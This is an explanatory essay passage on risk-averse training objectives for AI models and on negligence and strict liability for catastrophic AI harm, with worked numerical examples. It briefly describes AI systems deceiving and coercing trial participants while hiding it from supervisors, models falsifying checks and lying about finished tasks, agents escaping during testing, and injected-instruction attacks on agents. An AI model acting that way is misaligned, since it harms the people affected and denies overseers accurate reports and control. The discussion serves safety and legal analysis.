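Sunstein himself makes the most general objection to strict rules. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he considers the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which forbids an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no serious risk. He argues that precautions pose serious risks too. A government that keeps a drug off the market until it is proven safe may let patients die while they wait, and one that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both the drug and the delay, and so would forbid every option. People overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others.

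British nuclear regulators, for example, currently cannot take a reactor's climate benefit into account in individual decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in England, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. A safety measure that delays the reactor may reduce the risk from radiation but increase the harm from burning gas, and regulators count only the reduced radiation risk. The government plans to change the law so that the nuclear regulator can consider climate, economic growth and national security.

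The objection defeats a rule that looks at only one option, but it does not show that every strict rule is incoherent. Lord Reid could tell a club to stop playing cricket on a dangerous ground because stopping would endanger nobody. Maximin compares the worst outcome of each option, including doing nothing, so it can choose between options when one of those outcomes is clearly less bad. But if Hawking was right that humanity's survival might depend on the LHC, running the machine and closing it could both end in extinction. Maximin would then rank them equally, and a judge would have to return to asking which disaster was more likely.

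## Which training objectives match the stricter legal rules?

A developer can also depart from simple balancing by training a model to minimize something other than its average loss. Four alternatives roughly resemble the stricter legal rules. To see how they differ, suppose a developer must choose among three policies (rules for how a system behaves).

- Policy A always loses 1, except for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,000,000.
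- Policy B loses nothing, except for a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5,000.
- Policy C always loses 20, because it refuses to act.

The average loss is 1.001 for A, 0.5 for B and 20 for C, so ordinary expected-loss training favors B.

### Four alternatives to the average

The simplest change is to give catastrophic losses extra weight. The objective becomes the sum, over every case x, of

p(x) × w(x) × loss(x),

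where w(x) is a factor F if the loss is above a chosen threshold and 1 if it isn't. With a factor of 10 for losses above 1,000, B's score rises from 0.5 to 5 and A's rises only to 1.01, so A is best. A factor of 2 would leave B narrowly ahead, and a factor above 19,000 would favor C.

Another option is to average the loss over only the worst fraction of cases, α. The name for this average is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a formula for rewards. In terms of losses, CVaR is the smallest value, over all choices of t, of

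t + (1/α) × average of max(loss − t, 0).

The best t is the loss at which the worst cases begin. For policy A and the worst 1% of cases, t is 1. The rare loss of 1,000,000 adds about 0.001 to the average. The formula multiplies this 0.001 by 100, so A's CVaR is about 1.1. B's is 50 and C's is 20. A is best again at this α, but B would have the lowest CVaR if α were more than about one half, and C would if α were less than about one in 19,000.

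A developer can instead set a limit on the probability of catastrophe and minimize the average loss among the policies that satisfy it:

minimize average loss, subject to P(loss > c) ≤ δ.

If c is 1,000 and δ is one in 100,000, B fails because its probability of catastrophe is ten times the limit. A and C both pass, and A has the lower average.

Finally, a developer can ignore averages and choose the policy with the smallest worst loss:

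minimize the maximum of loss(x) over all x in S,

where S is the set of cases that count. This rule picks C, which never loses more than 20.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.001 | 0.5 | 20 | B |
| Tenfold weight on losses above 1,000 | 1.01 | 5 | 20 | A |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1.1 | 50 | 20 | A |
| Average loss, with a one-in-100,000 limit on losses above 1,000 | 1.001 | Fails | 20 | A |
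| Worst possible loss | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20 | C |

### How close the legal parallels are

Giving catastrophes extra weight in a loss function resembles the disproportion factor in British safety law. But the British factor also applies to lesser harms, and it comes with a burden of proof on the employer that has no counterpart in a loss function.

A method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) comes closer on that point. It trains a model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the model's unsafe behavior. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Passing a one-in-100,000 limit with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

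CVaR only loosely matches the law's heightened concern for grave harm, such as Sunstein's suggestion that regulators might pay more than the expected loss to prevent a catastrophe. It selects the cases with the highest losses, however grave or minor the harm. A spelling checker also has a worst 1% of cases, and training on CVaR would concentrate on them even though they hurt nobody. A one-in-a-million disaster makes up only one ten-thousandth of the worst 1%.

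A limit on the probability of catastrophe resembles an outright prohibition, such as Lord Reid's rule against playing cricket where the risk is substantial, but training can use up whatever risk the limit allows. If the system could choose between A and B at random, it would do best to use B about a tenth of the time, which would raise the probability of catastrophe to the limit and reduce the average loss from 1.001 to about 0.95. A limit of zero would be a real prohibition, but language models choose their words by probability, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that their chance of producing a harmful output is rarely exactly zero.

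Training that minimizes the worst-case loss is the closest match, because it makes the same calculation as maximin. But Sunstein would reserve maximin for a few situations, while this objective applies it to every decision, even when the odds are well known.

### Probabilities and lists of cases

Every objective except the worst-case rule needs the probability of rare events. Suppose a developer estimates A's chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but it is really one in a million. With the correct probability, A's average loss is 2 and the tenfold weight raises its score to 11, so the weighted objective selects B instead. A's CVaR rises to 101, so the CVaR objective selects C. A still satisfies the one-in-100,000 limit, so the objective with that limit still selects A. All three selected A under the original estimate, and it would take millions of random trials to discover the error.

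The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but somebody has to list the cases that count. If the list omits A's catastrophe, A's worst loss is 1 and the rule picks A. If it also omits B's catastrophe, the rule picks B. A list can also be too long. Someone could imagine an emergency in which refusing to act produces a loss of a million, and then C would look as bad as A.

*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends optimizing for the worst case within a "credible" set of conditions, using an adversary to search the set for conditions that make the system fail. *Learning with catastrophes* proposes a test for what belongs in such a set. An episode counts as a catastrophe only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation, meaning one that people have a right to expect it to handle. This test is close to the law's idea of foreseeable harm and leaves a similar amount to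 judgment.

### Turning a limit into a penalty

Gradient descent lowers a number, so a developer who wants to impose a limit usually converts it into a penalty that changes during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) did this for language models, with one scoring model that measures helpfulness (the reward) and another that measures harm (the cost). As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the objective, the language model maximizes the average of

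reward − λ × (cost − d),

where d is the limit on average cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls when it is below.

A limit is therefore a weight that the training program keeps adjusting. In the three-policy example, a penalty of about 5,010 per catastrophe is enough to make A better than B. With a limit, the developer doesn't have to guess this number. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robots, notes that a fixed penalty makes the result sensitive to a hand-chosen weight. With the methods in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a developer can require that the probability of causing harm be at most 5%.

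But limiting the average cost does not limit the probability of a severe failure. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves this with a simple construction. If a model's answers to safety prompts are allowed to get worse by 0.1 on average, 5% of them could each get worse by 2 while the rest stay the same.

The penalty can also fail because the program measures harm badly. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small image-and-text model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. An automated scorer put the refusal rate for legitimate requests at 18% when it was actually 2%. The program therefore kept pushing the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harmful help. On about 1,000 adversarial test prompts, the model gave harmful help 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for a model trained without the limits.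 When Han corrected the scorer's averages, the rate of harmful help fell to 4.8%.

Han also shows that if training settles at the limit, the true rate of harm equals the limit minus the scorer's error, which is negative when the scorer misses harm. With a 10% limit and a scorer that misses five percentage points of harm, the model would settle at a true rate of 15% while appearing to comply.

A second fault can cancel the penalty. A popular training method compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by how widely the scores vary. A larger λ increases both the differences and the variation, so it has no effect. In Han's runs with this fault, the harm rate was 10.2%, no better than training without a limit. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, proposed rescaling the reward and each constraint separately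 before combining them, and Han's best result uses their method. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applied the method to agents that make clinical decisions, but warns that it does not guarantee that an agent will satisfy the safety limit.

### Experiments on the worst cases

Objectives that concentrate on bad outcomes seem to reduce them. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that gave safe answers to 55% of test prompts. Training with a limit on the average harm score raised this to 93%. They also trained versions to have lower harm scores than the starting model across the whole range of outcomes, with various weights on the worst ones. The version with CVaR weights reached 97%. Its worst answers were less harmful than those of the model with the average limit, but its average harm score was slightly higher and its answers were less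 helpful.

That test used the same scorer that guided the training. When a separate model compared answers to a new set of harmful prompts, it rated the CVaR version's answers less harmful than the average-limit version's 29% of the time and more harmful 25% of the time, with ties on the rest. This difference is small given how much the results varied between runs.

Liu and colleagues compared different values of α on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using an earlier method from *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows scores for models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of their answers. Higher scores are better.

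| Task and measure | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm, worst 20% of answers | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harm, worst 80% of answers | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 20% of answers | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews, worst 80% of answers | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Concentrating on the worst answers improved both measures of harm. For film reviews, it improved the worst answers but lowered the broader average. Those scores varied widely between runs, however. Liu and colleagues also trained a single model with an adjustable α, which did almost as well as models trained for each value. A developer could make this model more cautious for medical advice than for fiction.

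The worst tenth of answers is a much broader group than one-in-a-million disasters, and using a smaller α to narrow it makes training harder. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains that such training can be slow because the model learns only from the worst runs. With an α of 1%, it learns from only one run in every 100.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model to produce bad outputs, then lowers the main model's probability of giving them. In one test, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens (short pieces of text), few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced that probability quickly, then made little further progress. The new method brought it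 much lower, with nearly the same average reward. In tests on models with up to a billion parameters, the method also gave a better tradeoff between average performance and bad outputs.

This is the most promising of these methods for rare harms, because it doesn't require them to occur first. But if the main model already behaves well, the second model may find too few bad outputs to learn from. The second model is also harmful by design, so a developer would have to keep it from being stolen.

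Entesari and Fazlyab tested a limit on the share of failures. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, can undo a model's safety training. They allowed the model's loss on a safe answer to rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. They then fine-tuned three models on tasks in which half of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, on judging the sentiment of a text and on school mathematics.

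| | Sentiment: harmful answers | Sentiment: accuracy | Mathematics: harmful answers | Mathematics: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The limit kept harm near its starting level on both tasks. It lowered accuracy only slightly on sentiment, but on mathematics it kept the model from learning most of what it otherwise would have. The limit also preserves only the safety a model already has. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 79% of the test prompts before fine-tuning and to about as many afterward.

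Gradient descent can't work with a simple count of failures, so Entesari and Fazlyab replaced the count with a smoother measure. With their settings, this measure is ten times the amount by which an example gets worse, or zero if it improves. They therefore enforced a limit on an average, but a strict one. The average worsening, with improvements counted as zero, could be at most 0.005, so no more than 5% of the examples could get worse by more than 0.1.

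A tail measure can also guide an agent after training. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples several possible outcomes before each step and estimates the harm from the worst ones. If that exceeds what remains of the harm allowed for the whole task, the system rejects the step and tries another. Attacks that insert malicious instructions succeeded 48% of the time against GPT-5.2 with this check and 70% without any defense.

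When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an average, the attacks succeeded 78% of the time, more often than with no defense. This is weaker evidence for tail measures than it looks, because an average is never higher than the average of the worst cases, so the same budget would let more steps through. That wouldn't explain why the average did worse than no defense, so something else may have differed between the tests.

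These experiments all concern fairly common harms. The lowest harm rate Han reports, 4.8% on adversarial prompts, is 4,800 times the one-in-100,000 limit in the three-policy example. The results show that developers can shift a model's behavior toward a limit or away from its worst answers, but not that they can verify that a model meets a limit strict enough for catastrophic harms.

### Average loss with a hard limit

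A hybrid standard would minimize the average loss from ordinary errors and keep the probability of catastrophe under a hard limit. *Learning with catastrophes* proposes a similar goal, in which an agent does as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. In the three-policy example, the hybrid standard selects A, which causes disasters less often than B and, unlike C, does not refuse to act.

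A is also the better choice under the tenfold weight, but if its ordinary loss rose from 1 to 6, the weighted objective would favor B, because enough small reductions in ordinary loss can outweigh a disaster. The hybrid would still favor A. This is its main advantage, and a good reason to prefer it when a loss is irreversible.

The main difficulty is where to set the threshold. B's disaster is a loss of 5,000, so raising the threshold from 1,000 to 6,000 would make B acceptable and the hybrid would pick it, although B would be just as dangerous. The threshold should depend on whether those affected could recover, because a loss of $5,000 that a bank would hardly notice could ruin a household. If developers set the threshold too low, they will get systems like C. Han's second limit, on refusing legitimate requests, guards against that.

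Small harms can also add up to a catastrophe. An agent that leaked customers' records one at a time might never exceed a limit on single actions. A budget for the whole task, like the one Pan and colleagues use, would catch this if it counted each leak. Small risks also accumulate, so the limit on probability has to cover the whole period of use, not just one decision.

Once a policy satisfies the limit, the hybrid objective does little to make it safer. A developer could follow the British approach of applying the gross disproportion test below an upper limit on risk, by keeping an extra weight on catastrophes even when the policy satisfies the limit.

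Sometimes no useful policy will meet the limits. If the risk limit were one in 10 billion, A would fail and only C would remain. A limit on refusals would then exclude C too. The consistent response would be not to release the system, but a developer under commercial pressure may prefer to relax a limit.

Training alone can't make the limit hard, because it enforces the limit only approximately and only on sampled cases. *Assured autonomy* describes adding a separate safeguard that blocks forbidden actions and lets the learned system operate freely within safe bounds. For example, a company could give a purchasing agent an account that holds $10,000 and has no credit, so that the agent couldn't spend more than that by mistake. Dangerous advice is much harder to block, because the safeguard has to recognize it. If the safeguard is another trained model, it has its own error rate.

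## Can negligence law restrain developers of AI that could cause a catastrophe?

A developer under commercial pressure has less reason to relax a safety limit if it expects to pay for the resulting harm. Negligence law can create that expectation for ordinary accidents. But a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns, in which case the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent.

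### Companies that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell worked out how much care a judgment-proof injurer takes. A firm with assets W can lose no more than W in a lawsuit. Under strict liability it therefore chooses the level of care, x, that minimizes

x + p(x) × min(L, W),

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the loss and the firm's assets.

In the earlier example of a firm doing a dangerous job, the probability of an accident was p(x) = 0.1 × e^(−0.01x), where x is the firm's spending on care in dollars. Suppose an accident would now cost $1 million and the firm has only $10,000. The best amount to spend on care is about $691, which reduces the risk to one in 10,000. But the firm can lose only what it has, so it treats the accident as a $10,000 loss and spends about $230. That leaves a 1% risk and $10,000 of expected harm, of which the firm expects to pay $100.

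A negligence rule that required $691 of care would not change this firm's behavior, though richer firms respond differently. Complying would cost this firm $691, while ignoring the rule would cost it $330 ($230 for care plus $100 in expected liability).

| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $230 | $230 |
| $100,000 | $461 | $461 |
| $400,000 | $599 | $691 |
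| $1 million | $691 | $691 |

Under negligence, the firm takes due care once it has about $368,000, because doing so frees it from all liability. Under strict liability, it takes full care only if it could pay the whole $1 million.

The same pattern holds if every dollar figure is a million times larger. A developer with $10 billion that might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe would spend $230 million on care when $691 million would be best. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, its owners lose no more money if the disaster is bigger. In Noema magazine, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Those deaths would already bankrupt the company, so it would have no financial reason to care if the system might kill two million.

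A capped loss function has the same effect on a model. Developers sometimes cap large losses so that a few extreme cases don't destabilize training. If a program capped the accident's loss at $10,000, gradient descent on the total cost would also settle at $230 of care. A developer can fix this by raising the cap, since nobody has to pay a training loss, but a court can't increase a company's assets. After human extinction, nobody could sue, so the company's liability would be zero however large its assets had been.

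### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts or legislatures would apply strict liability to training and deploying dangerous AI systems, as they do to blasting with explosives. If a system caused harm that the developer could afford to pay for, and the incident suggested that a catastrophe had been possible, the victims would also receive punitive damages for that risk.

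Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages would divide that $2 billion among the 100 victims, so each would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000 for their injuries.

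*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post in which Weil sets out the calculation, gives each victim's share as

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected injury would halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If it would cut that risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the compensable harms. In the clinical trial the victims are alike, so EP equals EA and the formula gives $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million), or $20 million.

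The example works only if the smaller harm was certain to happen. If there was only a 10% chance that the trial would go wrong in this way, an award of $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it imposed. The award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. The formula gives that result if CT is the *expected* harm of $1 million. But the post also suggests that juries could use the harm the system actually did, $10 million, which would again make the award too small.

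The rarer such warnings are, the larger the awards must be. With a 1% chance of a smaller harm, the award would have to be $200 billion. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil said that insurance policies currently max out at around $10 billion, although the original paper assumed that companies could insure against losses of up to $1 trillion. An award that exceeds the developer's assets and insurance again raises the judgment-proof problem.

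The same limit applies when the risk itself is large. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $80 billion. A very large company might be able to pay that. A one-in-10,000 chance has an expected cost of $8 trillion, which no company could pay.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance. A regulator would decide how much harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after persuading an insurer to cover that amount or investors to put up the money. This would also restrain developers who dismiss the danger, because they would have to convince someone more cautious. Weil rejects a liability cap like the one for nuclear plants, arguing that regulators know how to make reactors safe but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. But if no insurer would cover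 a trillion-dollar risk, the requirement would amount to a ban, and insurers would in effect decide which models people could use.

Current law is also an obstacle, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and hesitate to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but that legislation would be faster and would let developers know about the liability before they make their decisions.

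### Fixing the symptom

A developer could avoid the punitive damages by preventing the small harms and leaving the large risk in place. Suppose the developer could spend $50 million to stop the system from deceiving trial participants, or $500 million to remove whatever made the system willing to deceive people. Either fix would end the lawsuits, so a developer that considered only its liability would choose the cheaper one. The 0.2% chance of catastrophe would then remain, with no warning of it.

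The formula gives some protection through EP. Suppose a system causes two harms of $5 million each, and EP is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The average is 0.6, so the first group of victims would receive about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion and the second about $333 million. The developer then has the most reason to prevent the first kind of harm, and preventing that kind also makes a catastrophe less likely. But EP only divides the money among people who sue, so if the developer prevents every smaller harm, nobody can receive it.

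Weil accepts that the proposal would work poorly if warning incidents are rare or if the cheapest way to prevent them does not reduce the larger danger, but sees no strong reason to expect either. The second problem seems more likely than Weil suggests, because developers commonly correct a model by training it on the failures they have found. This lowers its loss on those cases but may do little about cases nobody has seen.

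The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed what he called "foom liability", after a nickname for a sudden, runaway improvement in AI. As Filan describes it, a court would check a smaller incident for features associated with AI killing everyone, such as whether the system had been improving itself. Punitive damages would grow by a fixed formula with each feature present. If each feature tripled the damages, for example, a $1 million harm with five of them would cost the developer $243 million.

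Hanson's wish to limit the discretion of judges and juries has some merit, because Weil's formula requires jurors to quantify a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil argues that jurors' estimates need only be right on average, since developers respond to the liability they expect. But Jaeger's experiments involved far smaller losses, and nobody knows whether jurors' errors about trillion-dollar risks would cancel out.

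Weil objected that Hanson's formula is arbitrary. It gives every feature equal weight, and jurors would still have to decide whether a somewhat self-improving system counts as self-improving. Filan suggested a compromise in which experts would spend a year designing a simple formula that came close to Weil's results. Weil liked the idea but doubted that anyone could do it yet. Hanson's rule also depends on a smaller incident, so a developer could escape it in the same way.

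### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Weil would replace negligence with strict liability for catastrophic AI risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence as the main rule and have judges adapt it.

Strict liability can discourage developers from letting their models give useful answers, because developers don't collect all the benefits of those answers. Suppose an answer to a question about drug doses is worth $10 to the person who asks, earns the developer $1 and carries $2 of expected harm. People are better off with the answer, but under strict liability the developer would lose $1 by giving it, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence the developer could let the model answer, as long as it took reasonable care.

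Shavell and Weil would address this with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to refuse that particular question. Only a subsidy for each useful capability would help, and a legislature is unlikely to design one well. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes strict liability for every kind of AI harm.

A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. The rule would presumably cover a model that can attack a power grid by itself. It is less clear whether it would cover one that finds flaws in complicated software, or in simple software. These capabilities differ in how much risk they create and how good the reasons for releasing them are, and a negligence court would weigh both anyway. One reason to release a model that helps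 attackers is that it may help defenders more.

Negligence also covers more situations than product liability, the special rules for defective products. Those rules generally apply to products a company sells or distributes, so they may not cover a stolen model or one that does damage while the developer is still testing it. OpenAI's agents were in internal testing when they escaped in July 2026.

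Ramakrishnan and Weil disagree about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Weil argues that negligence concerns precautions, so a developer is not liable if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat the release itself as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company violates its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid's rule that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk is similar.

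If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence law can address a risk that no amount of care would remove, such as the earlier example of a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer who argues that nobody could have predicted what its model did. This remains a prediction, because the article found no case in which an AI developer had tried that defense.

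Weil makes the stronger argument about new precautions. A court applying negligence will mostly require precautions that are already well established. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for every harm it causes, so it has a reason to look for new ones. This matters a great deal when nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe. The incentive is strongest for developers rich enough to pay for the harm.

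### Does negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a company near insolvency better incentives than strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, one with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has the same 1% chance of losing everything either way, so it will choose whichever is more profitable. Under negligence, it might escape liability by choosing the safer one.

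In the article's second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. The risk is 2% without a safety program, and the developer can choose among three programs.

| Safety program | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
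| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programs. That is true of the advanced program, because if a court required only that much care, complying would cost the developer $50 million, which is $10 million less than the basic program would.

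But a court that followed the Hand formula would require the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million. The developer would stay with the basic program instead, because its expected cost is $60 million. It would comply only if it had at least $30 billion in assets, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. Negligence does work better than strict liability when damages could bankrupt the developer, but in this example the improvement is modest unless courts require less care than they should. The calculation leaves out lost reputation, which might matter more to a company than damages.

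Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes deciding where to impose liability without fault by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. The answers conflict for an AI catastrophe because the developer is probably best placed to reduce the risk, but no one could insure the whole loss.

### Liability for looking

Any kind of liability can discourage a developer from investigating its own models. If a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that the danger exists and that the company knew about it. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Ford's cost estimates for the Pinto created a similar problem. Ramakrishnan considers this problem especially serious for AI because the public depends on developers to discover what their models might do.

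Strict liability would not solve the problem and could worsen it. A victim would still have to prove which model caused the harm. There are logs if a hacker uses a model through the developer's own service, but there may be no record if the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download. Strict liability can therefore create less legal risk for the developer when the release is more dangerous. Under negligence, the developer must at least consider that a jury may find the release careless.

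Liability can also make a company in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a $60 billion claim. It could rush out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $100 billion and a 90% chance of doing another $50 billion of harm. On average, society would lose $35 billion. But the owners will get nothing if the company doesn't release the model, and they have a 10% chance of keeping $90 billion if it does.

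For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability cannot be the main protection against catastrophe and that developers urgently need supervision before harm occurs. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article says these capabilities are now emerging. It also suggests extra damages for developers who fail to look for and disclose harms, and personal liability for directors who did not hire independent investigators before a catastrophe.

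### Proving B, P and L

Suppose the developer in the last example stopped at the advanced program, and its victims sued. B would be the additional $150 million for the comprehensive program, which would have lowered P by 0.4 percentage points. With L at $200 billion, the developer left $800 million of expected harm in place to save $150 million, so it was negligent.

Real plaintiffs would have no such table. They could probably find the direct cost of a precaution in the developer's budgets. But B also includes what other people lose while a release is delayed, such as patients who would have received a better diagnosis. L is hard to estimate before a catastrophe happens, though less hard afterward.

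P, the probability of harm, is the hardest term to prove. The comprehensive program is worth its extra cost if it lowers the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points, but measuring so small a change directly would take thousands of trials, which can't be run when the outcome being measured is a catastrophe.

Plaintiffs can sometimes argue negligence without estimating P. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, the complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. A jury can decide whether a careful company would have behaved that way, much as Hand judged the bargee's absence.

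Ramakrishnan would make this easier with a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging a suicide, the jury could infer carelessness without further evidence. A stronger version would make the developer prove it had been careful, as British safety law requires of employers. The rule would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert, since many of the people who understand these systems have worked for the developers, and may own shares in them or rely on them for access.

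Victims must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a test, they would have to show that the test would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have changed its plans. Weil thinks this is very hard to show because AI models are so opaque. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have relaxed the requirement before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

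Safety tests could supply some evidence about P. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* suggests using separate tests, for each route to catastrophe, to estimate the probability that the system is capable of following the route and the probability that it would do so if it could. If those were 5% and 2%, the risk from that route would be 0.1%, and the expected loss from a $1 trillion catastrophe would be $1 billion. Adding up the routes gives a minimum, because the testers may have missed some. The jury would have to use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made before the release, and ignore what the accident later revealed.

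A developer could also ask the model how likely it is to cause a disaster, but a low estimate would be poor evidence of safety. According to a report that Ramakrishnan quotes, companies have told the evaluation group METR that their models sometimes falsify checks and lie about finishing tasks. A model that would deceive its developer could also understate its own risk. An honest model might still be wrong, since it has no record of catastrophes to learn from.

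A high estimate would be more useful to a plaintiff. It wouldn't establish P, but it would show that the developer had been warned, and the plaintiff could then ask what the developer did about it. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to ask for an estimate. A law requiring developers to collect and disclose such estimates would remove that option.

### What would be worth spending?

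Even without a reliable P, we can roughly calculate how much care a given risk would justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones notes that this is more than a year's output per person, which was roughly $86,000 in the United States in 2024. Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or 5.8% of output, which Jones rounds to 5%.

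Jones also compares the risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same rate, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's output, or 0.7% a year for 20 years. The 0.7% is much less than 5% because the response to Covid cost far less than $10 million for each life at risk. It reflects what the country was willing to give up, not the most that would have been worthwhile.

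The 5% figure also assumes that the money eliminates the risk. If spending only lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would be worth at most $10,000 per person, or about 0.6% of output a year. Jones therefore uses a fuller economic model in which the result depends on how effective the spending is. In most of its scenarios, the model justifies spending at least 1% of output a year, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

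If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, would be worth roughly $3.4 billion. Under the Hand formula, a developer would be negligent if it left out a safety measure that did this for $1 billion. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the measure would reduce its expected liability by only $10,000, even if someone survived to sue.

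### The law in December 2026

Ordinary negligence law already applies to AI developers in the United States, and legislators have begun to add other rules. The table lists statutes and bills that Ramakrishnan discusses, three federal proposals that the news outlet Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and the European Union's new directive.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main approach |
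|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposed in Congress | Lawsuits based on product liability |
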